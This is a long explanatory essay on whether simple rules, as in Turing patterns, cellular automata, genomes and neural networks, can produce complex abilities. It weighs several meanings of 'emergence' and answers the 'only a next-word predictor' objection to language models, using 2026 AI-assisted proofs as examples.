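The skin of the ocellated lizard behaves as a cellular automaton. Each scale is green or black, and its chance of switching colour depends on the colours of its neighbours. Fofonjka and Milinkovitch (2021), in *Reaction-diffusion in a growing 3D domain of skin scales*, simulated a Turing-type process on realistic lizard skin and found that the thinner skin between scales is enough to make each scale take a single colour. The full automaton needs 16 probabilities, but *Modeling convergent scale-by-scale skin color patterning in multiple species of lizards* reports that a model with two parameters produces the same mix of neighbouring colours as adult skin. A very short rule can therefore describe part of a real animal, but carrying it out takes living cells and skin of a particular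 shape.

The evidence is weaker on what the chemicals are and how the circuits work. *Gap junctions in Turing-type periodic feather pattern formation* (2024) says that the identity of the morphogens is still poorly understood 72 years after Turing's proposal, and that mechanical forces also help to arrange feathers. In *WNT signaling coordinately controls mouse limb bud outgrowth*, an expanded version of the digit network still forms patterns, but by using up a substance instead of producing an inhibitor.

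Muzatko and colleagues note that simple activator-inhibitor models often work only for a narrow and unrealistic range of parameter values. Their more realistic model of signalling in finger joints has 14 components and 20 free parameters. They found that some realistic circuits keep working when any single parameter changes, so the added detail may help explain why real patterns are reliable.

Turing's mechanism explains how some repeated structures get their spacing, but not how a whole hand forms, let alone a brain. Turing called his model "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification", and was willing to take much as given. To explain the shape of a leg, for example, he would have started from a known distribution of the chemical that triggers leg formation.

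### How much a genome can specify

In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen compares the size of the genome with the size of a full description of the brain's wiring. He concludes that the genome must contain something much more compact than a wiring diagram.

Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits to record, for a total of 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this difference concerns the brain. Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits, which is about as much information as 25 million words of English.

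Nielsen estimates that describing the brain's wiring would take about 70 quadrillion bits, assuming 100 trillion connections and ten numbers to describe each. That is more than 500 million times larger. The genome therefore cannot list the connections and must specify a broad architecture and some basic principles, which are enough for a child who grows up in a reasonable environment to become intelligent.

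The figure of 125 million bits describes only the difference between human and chimpanzee brains. Specifying a whole brain could take much more information. Nielsen acknowledges that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what humans and chimpanzees share, though he guesses otherwise. But even the whole human genome, at about 3 billion base pairs or 6 billion bits, is about ten million times smaller than his figure for the wiring, so his main conclusion still holds.

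It is less clear that the principles are few. Nielsen cites an experiment in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a rough version of the map found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could learn to respond to lights from different directions. This suggests that different parts of the brain share some principles of learning, although the tests of vision were crude.

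The AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued that intelligence comes from many different mechanisms, citing the brain's hundreds of regions with different structures. Nielsen replies that a common principle could produce those differences, but accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. He doubts that a program of under a thousand lines could ever produce intelligence.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, makes a similar comparison but draws a different lesson. Zador counts about $10^{14}$ connections and allows 37 bits for each, enough to pick out one neuron among 100 billion, for a total of 3.7 quadrillion bits. This is lower than Nielsen's total because it records only where each connection goes. The genome can hold about one gigabyte, which is several hundred thousand times too little. A genome can specify all the wiring of a tiny worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections,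 but a mammal's genome has to contain rules for wiring instead. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck".

Nielsen emphasises how little the genome contains, while Zador emphasises how much evolution has put into it. A colt can walk within hours and spiders are born ready to hunt, so they can hardly have learned these skills from experience. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Evolution has also prepared the brain to learn quickly. Rats, for example, have an innate tendency to form a mental map, and they fill in the map of a particular place by exploring it.

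Zador also judged in 2019 that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since made that judgement out of date, but his point about animals does not depend on it. A newborn brain is a poor example of a simple system that becomes intelligent through experience alone, because natural selection has already shaped much of its structure.

Both versions also leave open how complex the finished wiring is, because the large totals show only how long a list of the connections would be, and a regular structure can be described without a list. Zador gives the example of a nervous system in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. Listing the connections would take an enormous number of bits, but one short rule produces them.

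### What development starts from

Development is a good example of local rules. In the late nineteenth century, Hans Driesch and Thomas Morgan cut sea urchin and amphibian embryos in two and found that the halves could make up for what was missing. *Evolutionary pathway and genetic mechanisms of fin-to-limb transition in vertebrates* explains that these results suggested cells respond to one another rather than each having a fixed fate. The review adds that biologists now recognise both self-organisation and more rigid programmes in development.

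The human genome is small compared with a list of the brain's connections, but it may not count as a *simple* set of rules, because it is very large compared with the rules of famous cellular automata. The table for Rule 110 takes 8 bits, and 18 bits are enough to pick out the Game of Life from its family of automata. The genome has 6 billion bits. Even if only one per cent of it mattered, that would be 60 million bits, millions of times more than either automaton needs.

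The genome's contents are also far from arbitrary. Turing suggested that genes shape the body by setting the rates of chemical reactions, and the worked example shows how much can depend on those rates. Selection has kept genomes whose rates, signals and timings produce a body that works. Anyone who cites embryos as proof of what simple rules do is therefore citing rules that were selected over a very long search.

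*Molecular Biology of the Cell* (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002) describes the genome as ultimately determining the pattern of the body, but the genome does nothing by itself either. Development begins with a fertilised egg, a living cell that already has the machinery to read DNA and make proteins. The embryo then needs warmth, nutrients and, in mammals, a womb. In the terms of the previous section, development has an elaborate starting state and a long rule.

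This leaves a gap in the defensive use of the simple-rules argument. Cellular automata have simple rules, and embryos develop into creatures that reason and plan, but neither example has both features. Embryos do show that a system can acquire rich abilities without any part understanding or overseeing the whole. This answers a critic who objects that a single artificial neuron only multiplies and adds, but it doesn't show that a system with such abilities can be described briefly.

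### A picture grown by a trained rule

*Growing Neural Cellular Automata* clearly shows the difference between local and simple rules. Mordvintsev and colleagues (2020) used a small neural network as the rule of a cellular automaton and trained it to grow a picture from one cell. Alexander Mordvintsev, a researcher at Google, told Quanta Magazine that the aim was to design a brick that would build a cathedral if you shook enough copies together.

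Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, trained eight models of this kind to grow a lizard, and describe the design in detail. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give its colour and opacity, and the other 12 have no assigned meaning, so cells can use them as memory or signals. At each step:

1. A cell takes in its own 16 numbers and measures how each one changes across the neighbouring cells, horizontally and vertically. This gives 48 numbers.
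2. A network with 128 units in its middle layer turns these into 16 changes, which the cell adds to its present numbers.
3. Only a random selection of cells update, about half of them in the original version, so the cells cannot rely on a shared clock.

Every cell uses the same network. Its two layers have $48 \times 128 + 128 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ weights, usually given as about 8,000 learned parameters.

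Training starts with random weights in the first layer and a rule that changes nothing. The program runs the automaton for 64 to 96 steps, compares the result with the target picture of a lizard, and uses gradient descent to adjust the weights. It also keeps a pool of earlier results and continues from them, which trains the rule to maintain the lizard as well as grow it. To train the rule to repair damage, the program erases circular patches from some of the pictures before running them again. After 10,000 rounds, a single cell grows into a lizard in about 50 steps.

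A cell in the finished lizard still responds only to its immediate neighbours, but the cells coordinate over much longer distances. Masumori and colleagues found correlated activity well beyond neighbouring cells, and when they blocked small changes in cells far from a wound, the lizard recovered less well.

Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* (2025) reports that an early butterfly regrew a damaged wing, which Mordvintsev had not trained it to do. Training for repair could also go wrong, and one system grew a third eye as protection against damage to its eyes. A trained rule can therefore have abilities that nobody directly trained it to have, which supports the defensive use of the argument, but these abilities arose in a rule that training had already fitted to a particular picture.

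That rule contains more numbers than the lizard picture it grows, which has 40 × 40 pixels with four values each, or 6,400 numbers. A lizard may not need that many. Quanta Magazine points out that networks usually need more parameters to learn a task than to perform it, and that a network written by hand can run the Game of Life with 25. The rule also does more than store a picture, since it can grow and repair one, but it is still too large for the lizard to count as complexity from almost nothing.

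Repeated patterns take far fewer parameters to produce than a specific shape such as a lizard. *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes trained automata that produce textures with as few as 68 parameters. A texture only has to look right overall, whereas a lizard needs its head and tail in particular places. *Self-Organising Textures* (2021) makes the same point about zebras, whose cells produce a certain kind of stripe without a blueprint for each stripe. Turing's mechanism suits stripes for the same reason, and its success with them is little evidence about structures whose parts all have to differ.

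The training conditions also affect whether a system develops a rule for growing a pattern. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment by Ben Hartl, Sebastian Risi and Michael Levin, who gave such automata a memory in which they could store the target pixel by pixel. When the only task was to reproduce one pattern, the system memorised it. When the researchers added noise, the system relied more on the network and acquired reusable skills, such as drawing lines, that let it learn a new pattern much faster.

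An important difference between biology and all these experiments is that evolution had no target, as the AI researcher Ken Stanley told Quanta Magazine. Mordvintsev's program compared its results with a picture of a lizard, whereas the rules that build a fish developed over hundreds of millions of years as the organisms that survived and reproduced passed them on.

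## Four meanings of "emergence"

People call gliders, embryos and the abilities of language models "emergent", but the word has at least four meanings, and an example that fits one may not fit another. Two cases help to distinguish these meanings: a glider crossing the grid in the Game of Life, and a language model that answers "95" when asked for 36 + 59.

In the weakest sense of emergence, a whole has a kind of property its parts cannot have. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls this nominal emergence and gives the example of a cup of water, which is transparent although a single molecule cannot be. The glider and the model both qualify, since no single cell travels and no single unit answers questions. But a circle also qualifies, because its points have no shape. Each of the four meanings requires more than this.

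### Strong emergence

The most demanding meaning goes back to the British philosopher C. D. Broad. *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (Broad, 1925) describes an ideal of "Pure Mechanism", in which the world consists of one kind of stuff, its particles affect one another in pairs by a single law, and the behaviour of any whole follows from combining those effects. Particles attracting one another by gravity come very close to this ideal. The Game of Life is fairly close, though its rule depends on the total number of live neighbours rather than on pairs.

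Emergent properties do not fit this ideal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains, Broad held that nobody could deduce such a property, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations. *Emergence's Collapse Problem* quotes his example of common salt, whose properties nobody could deduce by studying sodium, chlorine and their other compounds. The same elements in the same arrangement always make salt, but Broad thought an extra law of nature was needed to connect that arrangement with salt's properties. His example became less convincing soon after he wrote, when quantum chemistry weakened the boundary between physics and chemistry, and his view lost much of its following.

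In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no sign that science needs it.

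A glider is not strongly emergent, because its movement follows from the rule and the starting pattern. The model's answer is not strongly emergent either, because the weights, the question and the formulas for the units fix the probability of every possible next token. With enough time, a person could work out by hand that "95" is the most probable. The objection that real addition requires conscious understanding concerns consciousness rather than arithmetic.

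Strong emergence would undermine the simple-rules argument. The argument relies on systems whose simple rules are enough to produce complex behaviour, but lower-level rules alone don't produce a strongly emergent property.

### Weak emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a more modest notion for systems whose parts follow a rule. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, such as the starting state, but *only by simulation*. Simulating a system means applying its rule to the parts step by step.

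Bedau's main example is the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern in Life that takes 1,103 steps to settle. The rule and those five cells determine whether it will grow forever, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it. Bedau contrasts this with a rule he calls All Life, under which every cell is alive at the next step, whatever came before. Anyone can state the whole future of that grid without running it, so nothing in it is weakly emergent.

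Whether a glider passes this test depends on the question. The four steps drawn earlier move a lone glider one cell along a diagonal, and the cycle repeats, so after four million steps it will be a million cells further along. We can work this out without a simulation, so the glider's movement is not weakly emergent. But if the grid starts as a random scatter of live cells, the only way, in general, to find out whether a glider will appear within 100 steps is to run the grid. Of two random starts that Bedau shows, one had produced a glider by step 26 and the other had produced none by step 115.

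Chalmers uses the same term differently, calling a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is *unexpected* given the lower-level rules. Gliders qualify because they surprise people who have read only the rule. On this definition, a glider could be emergent for a beginner but not for an expert. Bedau wanted a definition that did not depend on the observer, and he stresses that even an imaginary, enormously fast calculator would have to go through the steps. *Setting the Demons Loose* objects that subjective and arbitrary choices enter such definitions anyway.

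One difficulty is deciding where simulation ends and ordinary reasoning begins. Running the R pentomino shows which objects remain at step 1,103, but it takes an argument, not just a finite run, to show that they will never grow again. For example, a 2 × 2 block on its own cannot change, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two. As Berenstain notes in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Paul Hovda proposed treating weak emergence as a matter of degree, so that a fact is more emergent the more simulation it requires. The lone glider then scores very low, with four steps, and the R pentomino much higher, with 1,103. This removes the need for a sharp line, but the scores still depend on which other methods of proof one allows.

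Berenstain objects that Bedau's definition counts some disordered states as emergent. If only simulation can show that a grid will end up in some patternless state, that state is weakly emergent, though there is nothing interesting in it to explain. Berenstain therefore also requires the state to have a description shorter than a list of all its cells. Taken literally, this still allows some patterns that look random. The centre column of Rule 30 looks random, but it can be described briefly by giving the rule, one black starting cell and a number of steps. Berenstain also wants the pattern to support predictions about unobserved cases, which is a more useful requirement.

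Running the language model is one way to find out that it will answer "95". An easier way is to test it on many sums, find that it is nearly always right, and predict its next answer by doing the sum oneself. But Bedau does not count rules learned from observation as derivations. A derivation without simulation would have to show from the weights that the model adds correctly. If researchers found one, that would show that the ability was never weakly emergent.

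The model's mistakes may be weakly emergent too, since running the model may be the only way to find out which sums it gets wrong. Weak emergence is therefore not evidence of ability. Bedau accepts this. He calls weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception" and allows that a knife's power to slice bread might qualify.

Training may also be weakly emergent. Perhaps nobody can derive whether gradient descent will turn a set of random weights into a network that adds, except by running the training. The simplicity of the training rule would then not help anyone predict its results, which would undermine the use of the simple-rules argument for prediction. Experience with similar models could still support a forecast, just as watching many random Game of Life grids shows how often gliders appear.

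### A new description at a larger scale

A third meaning comes from physics and is based on coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with fewer large-scale variables that still predict what matters. In principle, one could describe flowing water by giving the position and momentum of every molecule, but engineers predict the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, treat coarse-graining as the minimum that any claim of emergence requires.

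Krakauer and colleagues connect this view with the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 article *More Is Different*. Anderson was especially interested in symmetry. For example, the laws governing atoms favour no direction, but a crystal has definite axes, so describing it requires new concepts. They interpret the "different" in Anderson's title as the new large-scale variables and the rules those variables follow.

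They also list five conditions, and say that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation that has a simple description.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system forms compressed representations inside itself and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
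4. **Novel bases:** the system discovers a set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
5. **Generalization:** abilities that arise from one task help the system with different tasks.

Compression, novel bases and generalization suit systems that learn, and make little sense for a grid of cells. But a glider easily meets the minimum requirement. Its position, direction and place in the four-step cycle are enough to predict where it will go, as long as nothing gets in its way. People who build logic gates in Life rely on this when they plan with streams of gliders rather than single cells.

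The lone glider is therefore emergent in this sense because there is a short cut for predicting its path, and that same short cut means it is not weakly emergent. Still, one system can be emergent in both senses. In a later paper, Bedau imagines an irregular mess of cells that happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders. The only explanation for this stream is the separate histories of the cells involved. A glider gun can emit the same six gliders, but its stream also has a general explanation, because guns of many different designs all emit regular streams. If something had destroyed the first six gliders, the gun would have produced more. Bedau calls this kind of weak emergence robust, and holds that it reveals a real large-scale structure, whereas the accidental stream does not.

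Correct answers alone cannot show whether a language model's arithmetic involves such a structure. One model might store the answers to all 810,000 (900 × 900) additions of two three-digit numbers in a table, while another works with digits and carries. Both would give the same answers, but only the second model's answers could be explained briefly by a few internal variables. Krakauer and colleagues therefore insist on evidence from inside the network.

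Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of this kind when they examined how an Anthropic model adds two-digit numbers. Some pathways estimate the sum, and others compute its last digit. This is a promising start on a coarse-grained description. But Krakauer and colleagues quote the same study's remark that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" seems able to describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

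Krakauer and colleagues also have doubts because a language model, unlike water, takes much of its structure from its training data. They would hardly call a behaviour emergent if training had in effect programmed it into the network. They also distinguish emergent *capability* from emergent *intelligence*, by which they mean using a few compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems. A model that could solve every problem in mathematics would still lack this kind of intelligence if it relied on a vast collection of separate tricks. This is a demanding definition of intelligence, and one can accept their account of emergence without accepting it.

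### Abilities that appear in larger models

Machine-learning researchers often use "emergent" for something much easier to observe. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models' improvement cannot predict it. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a three-digit addition test, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

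Researchers dispute how sudden such improvements are. Even if they are sudden, this definition only compares models of different sizes, regardless of how a model's parts produce its behaviour. The largest model's addition would count as an emergent ability even if it had memorised all 810,000 sums. Gliders have no real counterpart to this kind of emergence, because nobody trains larger and larger versions of the Game of Life. The closest equivalent would be the size of the grid. A glider needs a grid larger than 2 × 2, but that doesn't explain how gliders work.

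In a looser sense, an emergent ability is any ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have. Krakauer and colleagues cite studies that call analogical and legal reasoning emergent in this sense. Chalmers proposed something similar in an unpublished 1990 note, which lists both the Game of Life and neural networks as examples. By one of its definitions, emergence occurs when a system designed on certain principles has interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals. If an operating system overloads at around 35 users, for example, the number 35 is emergent because it appears nowhere in the design.

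This makes emergence depend on how one describes the goal. A developer who trains a model only to predict text may never have thought about addition, yet the training rewards the model for predicting "95" wherever the text contains that sum. If the developer later uses reinforcement learning to reward correct sums, addition becomes an explicit goal, and the same ability, perhaps using the same mechanism, would stop being emergent.

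### When the meaning changes in the middle of an argument

A system can have a coarse-grained description without changing suddenly, and a sudden change need not bring a new one. Krakauer and colleagues point out that the behaviour of fluids counts as emergent whether or not anything abrupt happens. A program that is missing its last component, on the other hand, may fail every test and then pass them all once someone adds it, even though the program has not been reorganised into something with a simpler description.

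Because the meanings come apart in this way, an argument can go wrong without any of its sentences looking false:

1. As language models grow, they show emergent abilities, such as three-digit addition.
2. Emergence is the process by which many simple parts form a new kind of organisation, as in fluids.
3. So, as language models grow, they form new kinds of organisation.

The first premise rests on test scores, while the second is about coarse-graining. The conclusion follows only if the scores improved because of a new organisation inside the network, and plotting the scores doesn't by itself show this. Comparing the jump to water freezing makes the argument sound stronger than it is. Krakauer and colleagues note that temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model can mean a huge number of interdependent parameters, a huge body of text, or both.

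Calling test results "emergent" can likewise make them seem to be evidence of weak or strong emergence. Wei and colleagues claimed that some abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. This does not imply that such an ability can be derived only by simulation, as weak emergence requires, still less that the network's mechanisms could not explain it, as strong emergence requires.

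Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. If a jump in a model's addition scores is shown to come only from how the test was scored, that is a good reason to stop calling the improvement sudden. It does not show that the model lacks a compact internal method for addition, because the model could have developed one gradually.

The defensive use of the simple-rules argument does not depend on the word "emergence", only on examples of simple rules producing complex behaviour. The glider is one, however we classify it. The word is more likely to mislead in the predictive use, because calling an ability "emergent" can make it seem like the expected result of a general process when the only evidence is that some larger models have it.

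### Whether the word explains anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued in the 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence* that the word "emergence" usually explains nothing. In Yudkowsky's view, learning that intelligence is emergent doesn't let us make any new predictions about minds, though people treat it as an explanation of how intelligence works. Yudkowsky suggests deleting the word to see what is lost. "Intelligence is an emergent product of neurons" becomes "intelligence is a product of neurons", and nothing seems to be lost. Replacing "emergent" with "magical" leaves us equally ignorant. Yudkowsky does not object to saying that one thing emerges *from* another if a specific account of how it does so follows.

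This is a fair criticism of anyone who says that a language model can add because addition is emergent. But once weak emergence and coarse-graining are defined, calling something an example of either is a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, calling the R pentomino's fate weakly emergent means that there is no short cut for predicting it, and a mathematician could refute this by finding one. Bedau admits he knows of no proof that a short cut is impossible, and bases the claim on experience with Life. A more general result has been proved, which is that no single method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down, because Life can imitate any computer.

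Researchers can test a claim about coarse-graining by intervening in the system. Suppose they think one part of a language model represents the last digit of a sum. They could record the activity in that part while the model works out 36 + 59, then copy it into the same part while the model works out 36 + 58. If they are right, the answer should change from 94 to 95. If the answer stays the same or turns into nonsense, they have probably misunderstood that part.

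Yudkowsky's complaint still partly applies to weak emergence as an explanation. If a result can be derived only by simulation, a certain kind of explanation is unavailable, and pointing this out doesn't explain the result. A coarse-grained account is a better explanation, but only once someone has identified the variables and shown that they predict the model's answers.

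## The reply to "it only predicts the next word"

People who say that a language model "only predicts the next word" seldom spell out why that should matter. Written out in full, their argument is roughly this:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict text.
2. A trained system can do no more than its training objective describes.
3. Reasoning and understanding are more than predicting text.
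4. So a language model cannot reason or understand.

Kelsey Piper pointed out in The Argument that later training has made the first premise out of date for chatbots. According to Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten, commenters objected that this training only adds layers to a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction. Alexander therefore disputes only the second premise, as do people who use the simple-rules argument defensively.

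### The original stochastic parrots

The best-known version of the complaint comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. The paper described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. The models it discussed, such as BERT and GPT-3, were much closer to pure text predictors than today's chatbots are, so the first premise was a fair description at the time.

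The claim about meaning rests on a separate argument. The form of a language is its marks or sounds. Meaning connects that form to something outside language, such as a thing in the world or what a speaker wants to say. Text contains only the form, so a system that learns from text alone never encounters the connection, however well it predicts the next word. When its output seems meaningful, a human reader is supplying the meaning.

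Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to answer in place of one of the people. It manages small talk well enough. Then the other person, facing an angry bear with only some sticks, asks for help, and the octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

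The simple-rules argument doesn't answer this objection, which is about the training data rather than the simplicity of the rule. A more complicated rule trained on the same text would face it too. The comparison with natural selection doesn't help either, because animals evolved in contact with real things, such as bears. A defender of language models needs a different reply, for example that text carries a lot of information about the world, or that many newer models also learn from images. The octopus story now looks wrong as a prediction about behaviour, because current chatbots can suggest a way to use the sticks. But Bender and Koller could still argue that the advice means something only to the person reading it.

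### What a simple criterion allows

Natural selection is a clear counterexample to the premise that a system can do no more than its training objective describes. Selection favours whatever survives and reproduces, and it produced people who do mathematics. A criterion can even produce something that works against it. Alexander gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, though selection shaped his brain for reproduction.

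Olah's remark on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "the simplicity generates complexity" also appeals to evolution, but Olah was answering a different complaint, from people who agreed that neural networks work very well and were only disappointed by the simple recipe. Olah replied that the networks build a rich structure inside themselves, which people rarely look for because it is hard to understand. Olah also thought a question "calling out to be asked" was how people can have made systems that do things nobody knows how to program directly. Olah was therefore arguing for studying neural networks, and took their abilities for granted.

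Alexander's essay gives the fuller reply. It separates several levels at which one can describe a person or a model:

| Level | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What set up the learning | Evolution, which favours reproduction | AI companies, which seek profit |
| What the learning improves | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What the learning builds | A model of the world and methods such as carrying the one | Much the same, in Alexander's view |
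| How that works underneath | Activity in neurons, which the person cannot perceive | Patterns of numbers, which the model could not describe if asked |

Alexander thinks the critics mix these levels up by treating what the learning improves as a description of what it builds. To illustrate the difference, Alexander cites an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts line breaks, which found that Claude uses a geometrical method to track its position in the line.

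Next-token prediction can strongly reward correct addition. Suppose the training text contains many additions of two numbers between 10 and 99, all equally common, and each total is a single token. A model that has learned how often each total occurs, but ignores the two numbers being added, has an average loss of at least about 5. A model that gives the right total a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Gradient descent therefore favours changes that lead towards right answers, though a model that had memorised all 8,100 sums would score as well as one that had learned to add.

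### Why the reply shows only possibility

Natural selection also produced barnacles and oak trees, which can't do mathematics. The comparison with evolution therefore shows that a simple criterion can produce rich abilities but does not always do so.

Language models vary in the same way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained on the podcast that a tiny network learns where a sentence needs its nouns and verbs but is terrible at choosing ones that make sense. A slightly larger network writes good sentences but bad paragraphs. Since these networks can all have the same training objective, we can't tell from the objective alone what each one can or can't do.

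One reader thought Alexander was arguing in his essay that language models are about as intelligent as people. Another commenter at Astral Codex Ten replied that Alexander was arguing only that "it's just a next-token predictor" is irrelevant to whether they are. That narrower argument succeeds. In places Alexander also makes a stronger claim, that what goes on in both people and AIs looks like good, normal thinking. The comparison with evolution doesn't support this claim, which is about what happens inside the models.

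A careful sceptic can also replace the false premise with a weaker one. Perhaps training on prediction produces only what helps with prediction, and shallow patterns in text help enough that nothing like reasoning develops. The example of celibate monks doesn't count against this possibility. Researchers can test it by giving models problems that shallow patterns cannot solve.

### Whether brains also learn by prediction

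Alexander also makes the bolder claim that people are next-token predictors in the same sense as language models, with sensations in place of tokens. To predict what will happen when a tiger appears, a brain has to know things about tigers, such as that they pounce. Similarly, a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", though Alexander admits that this example is an oversimplification.

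The claim rests on predictive coding, the theory that the brain maintains a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict sensory input, and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. Alexander writes that neuroscientists increasingly consider predictive coding a key organising principle of the brain.

Few neuroscientists doubt that brains make predictions, but they disagree about whether prediction is the principle behind most of what the brain does or one activity among many. They also disagree about how well the evidence supports the theory that it is the main principle. For example, neurons often respond less to a sound after it has been repeated several times. Supporters of the theory explain that the brain has correctly predicted the sound, so there is little error to respond to. But the neurons may also respond less simply because they have just been active, and separating these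 explanations takes a carefully designed experiment.

Critics also complain that the theory is too flexible, because supporters can explain almost any result by supposing that the brain made a suitable prediction. Another difficulty is the "dark room" problem. If the brain's only aim were to avoid surprise, an animal could succeed by staying in a dark, silent room. Defenders answer that animals are born expecting to be fed and warm, so the room would soon surprise them. To critics, this seems to reintroduce needs and rewards by calling them expectations.

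Even if predictive coding is right about perception, people may not learn arithmetic by prediction, since children also learn from explanation, correction and praise. The bolder claim is therefore much less secure than the comparison with evolution. The reply also doesn't need it, because one counterexample refutes the premise that a system can do no more than its objective describes, and evolution is a counterexample however the brain learns.

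### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues would not call a model intelligent just because it clearly has some impressive ability. They compare language models with calculators, which contain many efficient methods for arithmetic and have long outperformed people at it, but cannot draw analogies between those methods or adapt one to a new purpose.

Their example of intelligence is the use of the inverse square law, by which an effect weakens with the square of the distance. Physicists have applied this one idea to gravity, electric charge, sound and light. A gifted mathematician, in their view, is likewise an analogy-maker who usually has "rather poor calculators". Such a person does *more with less*, explaining more and more with a modest set of ideas, whereas they suspect that language models do *more with more*.

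Krakauer and colleagues also point out how quickly people can learn from words. In one line of research, monkeys and humans learned associations between arbitrary symbols, and these associations depended on a hidden context. Both could work out the context by trial and error, and as they did, a characteristic pattern of brain activity developed. But a verbal instruction could produce the same pattern in a human within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that nobody had shown anything like this in a language model.

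They expected language models to exceed humans in many capabilities, and did not predict that the models would fail at difficult tasks. They called intelligence in these models "unproven" rather than impossible. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), Melanie Mitchell, one of the three, still argued that AI does not think or reason as humans do.

"More with less" is hard to apply fairly because the result depends on what one counts. A mathematician needs far less text and energy than a language model. But natural selection had already done much to shape the mathematician's brain, and a count that starts at birth leaves this out.

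### The mathematical results of 2026

Language models have since become capable of research that few people expected so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the change to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and is one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. In October it released 706 significant results at once.

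The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to locate, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had reported that Claude tried and failed to solve the problem, but in the process improved on a longstanding result about how many zeros must lie on the line.

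Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the theorem matched a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and they ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

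In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) greeted the news with a joke. Many readers missed it and rebuked Aaronson for using such a demeaning name for systems that had just proved the hypothesis.

The proof shows that a system that began as a text predictor can take part in original mathematical reasoning at the highest level, so nobody needs an analogy with evolution or the Game of Life to argue that this is possible. The analogy also gave no way to predict when it would happen. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

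The proof doesn't show that next-token prediction alone would have been enough, because Claude's training includes much more than that. Alpöge also guided the approach, though by Alpöge's own account Claude did far more of the work towards the end. Nor does the proof refute the argument about form and meaning. A Lean checker tests only whether each line follows from earlier ones by the rules, which makes formal proof close to the purest example of a task in which only form counts.

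### More with less?

Krakauer and colleagues can accept the proof as a capability, since they expected models to surpass people at many things. But it removes one of their doubts, about whether the abilities people report in language models are new or depend on memorised text. No model could have memorised a proof that nobody had yet found. It is also unlikely that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that this was a reasonable suspicion about the earlier results, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance.

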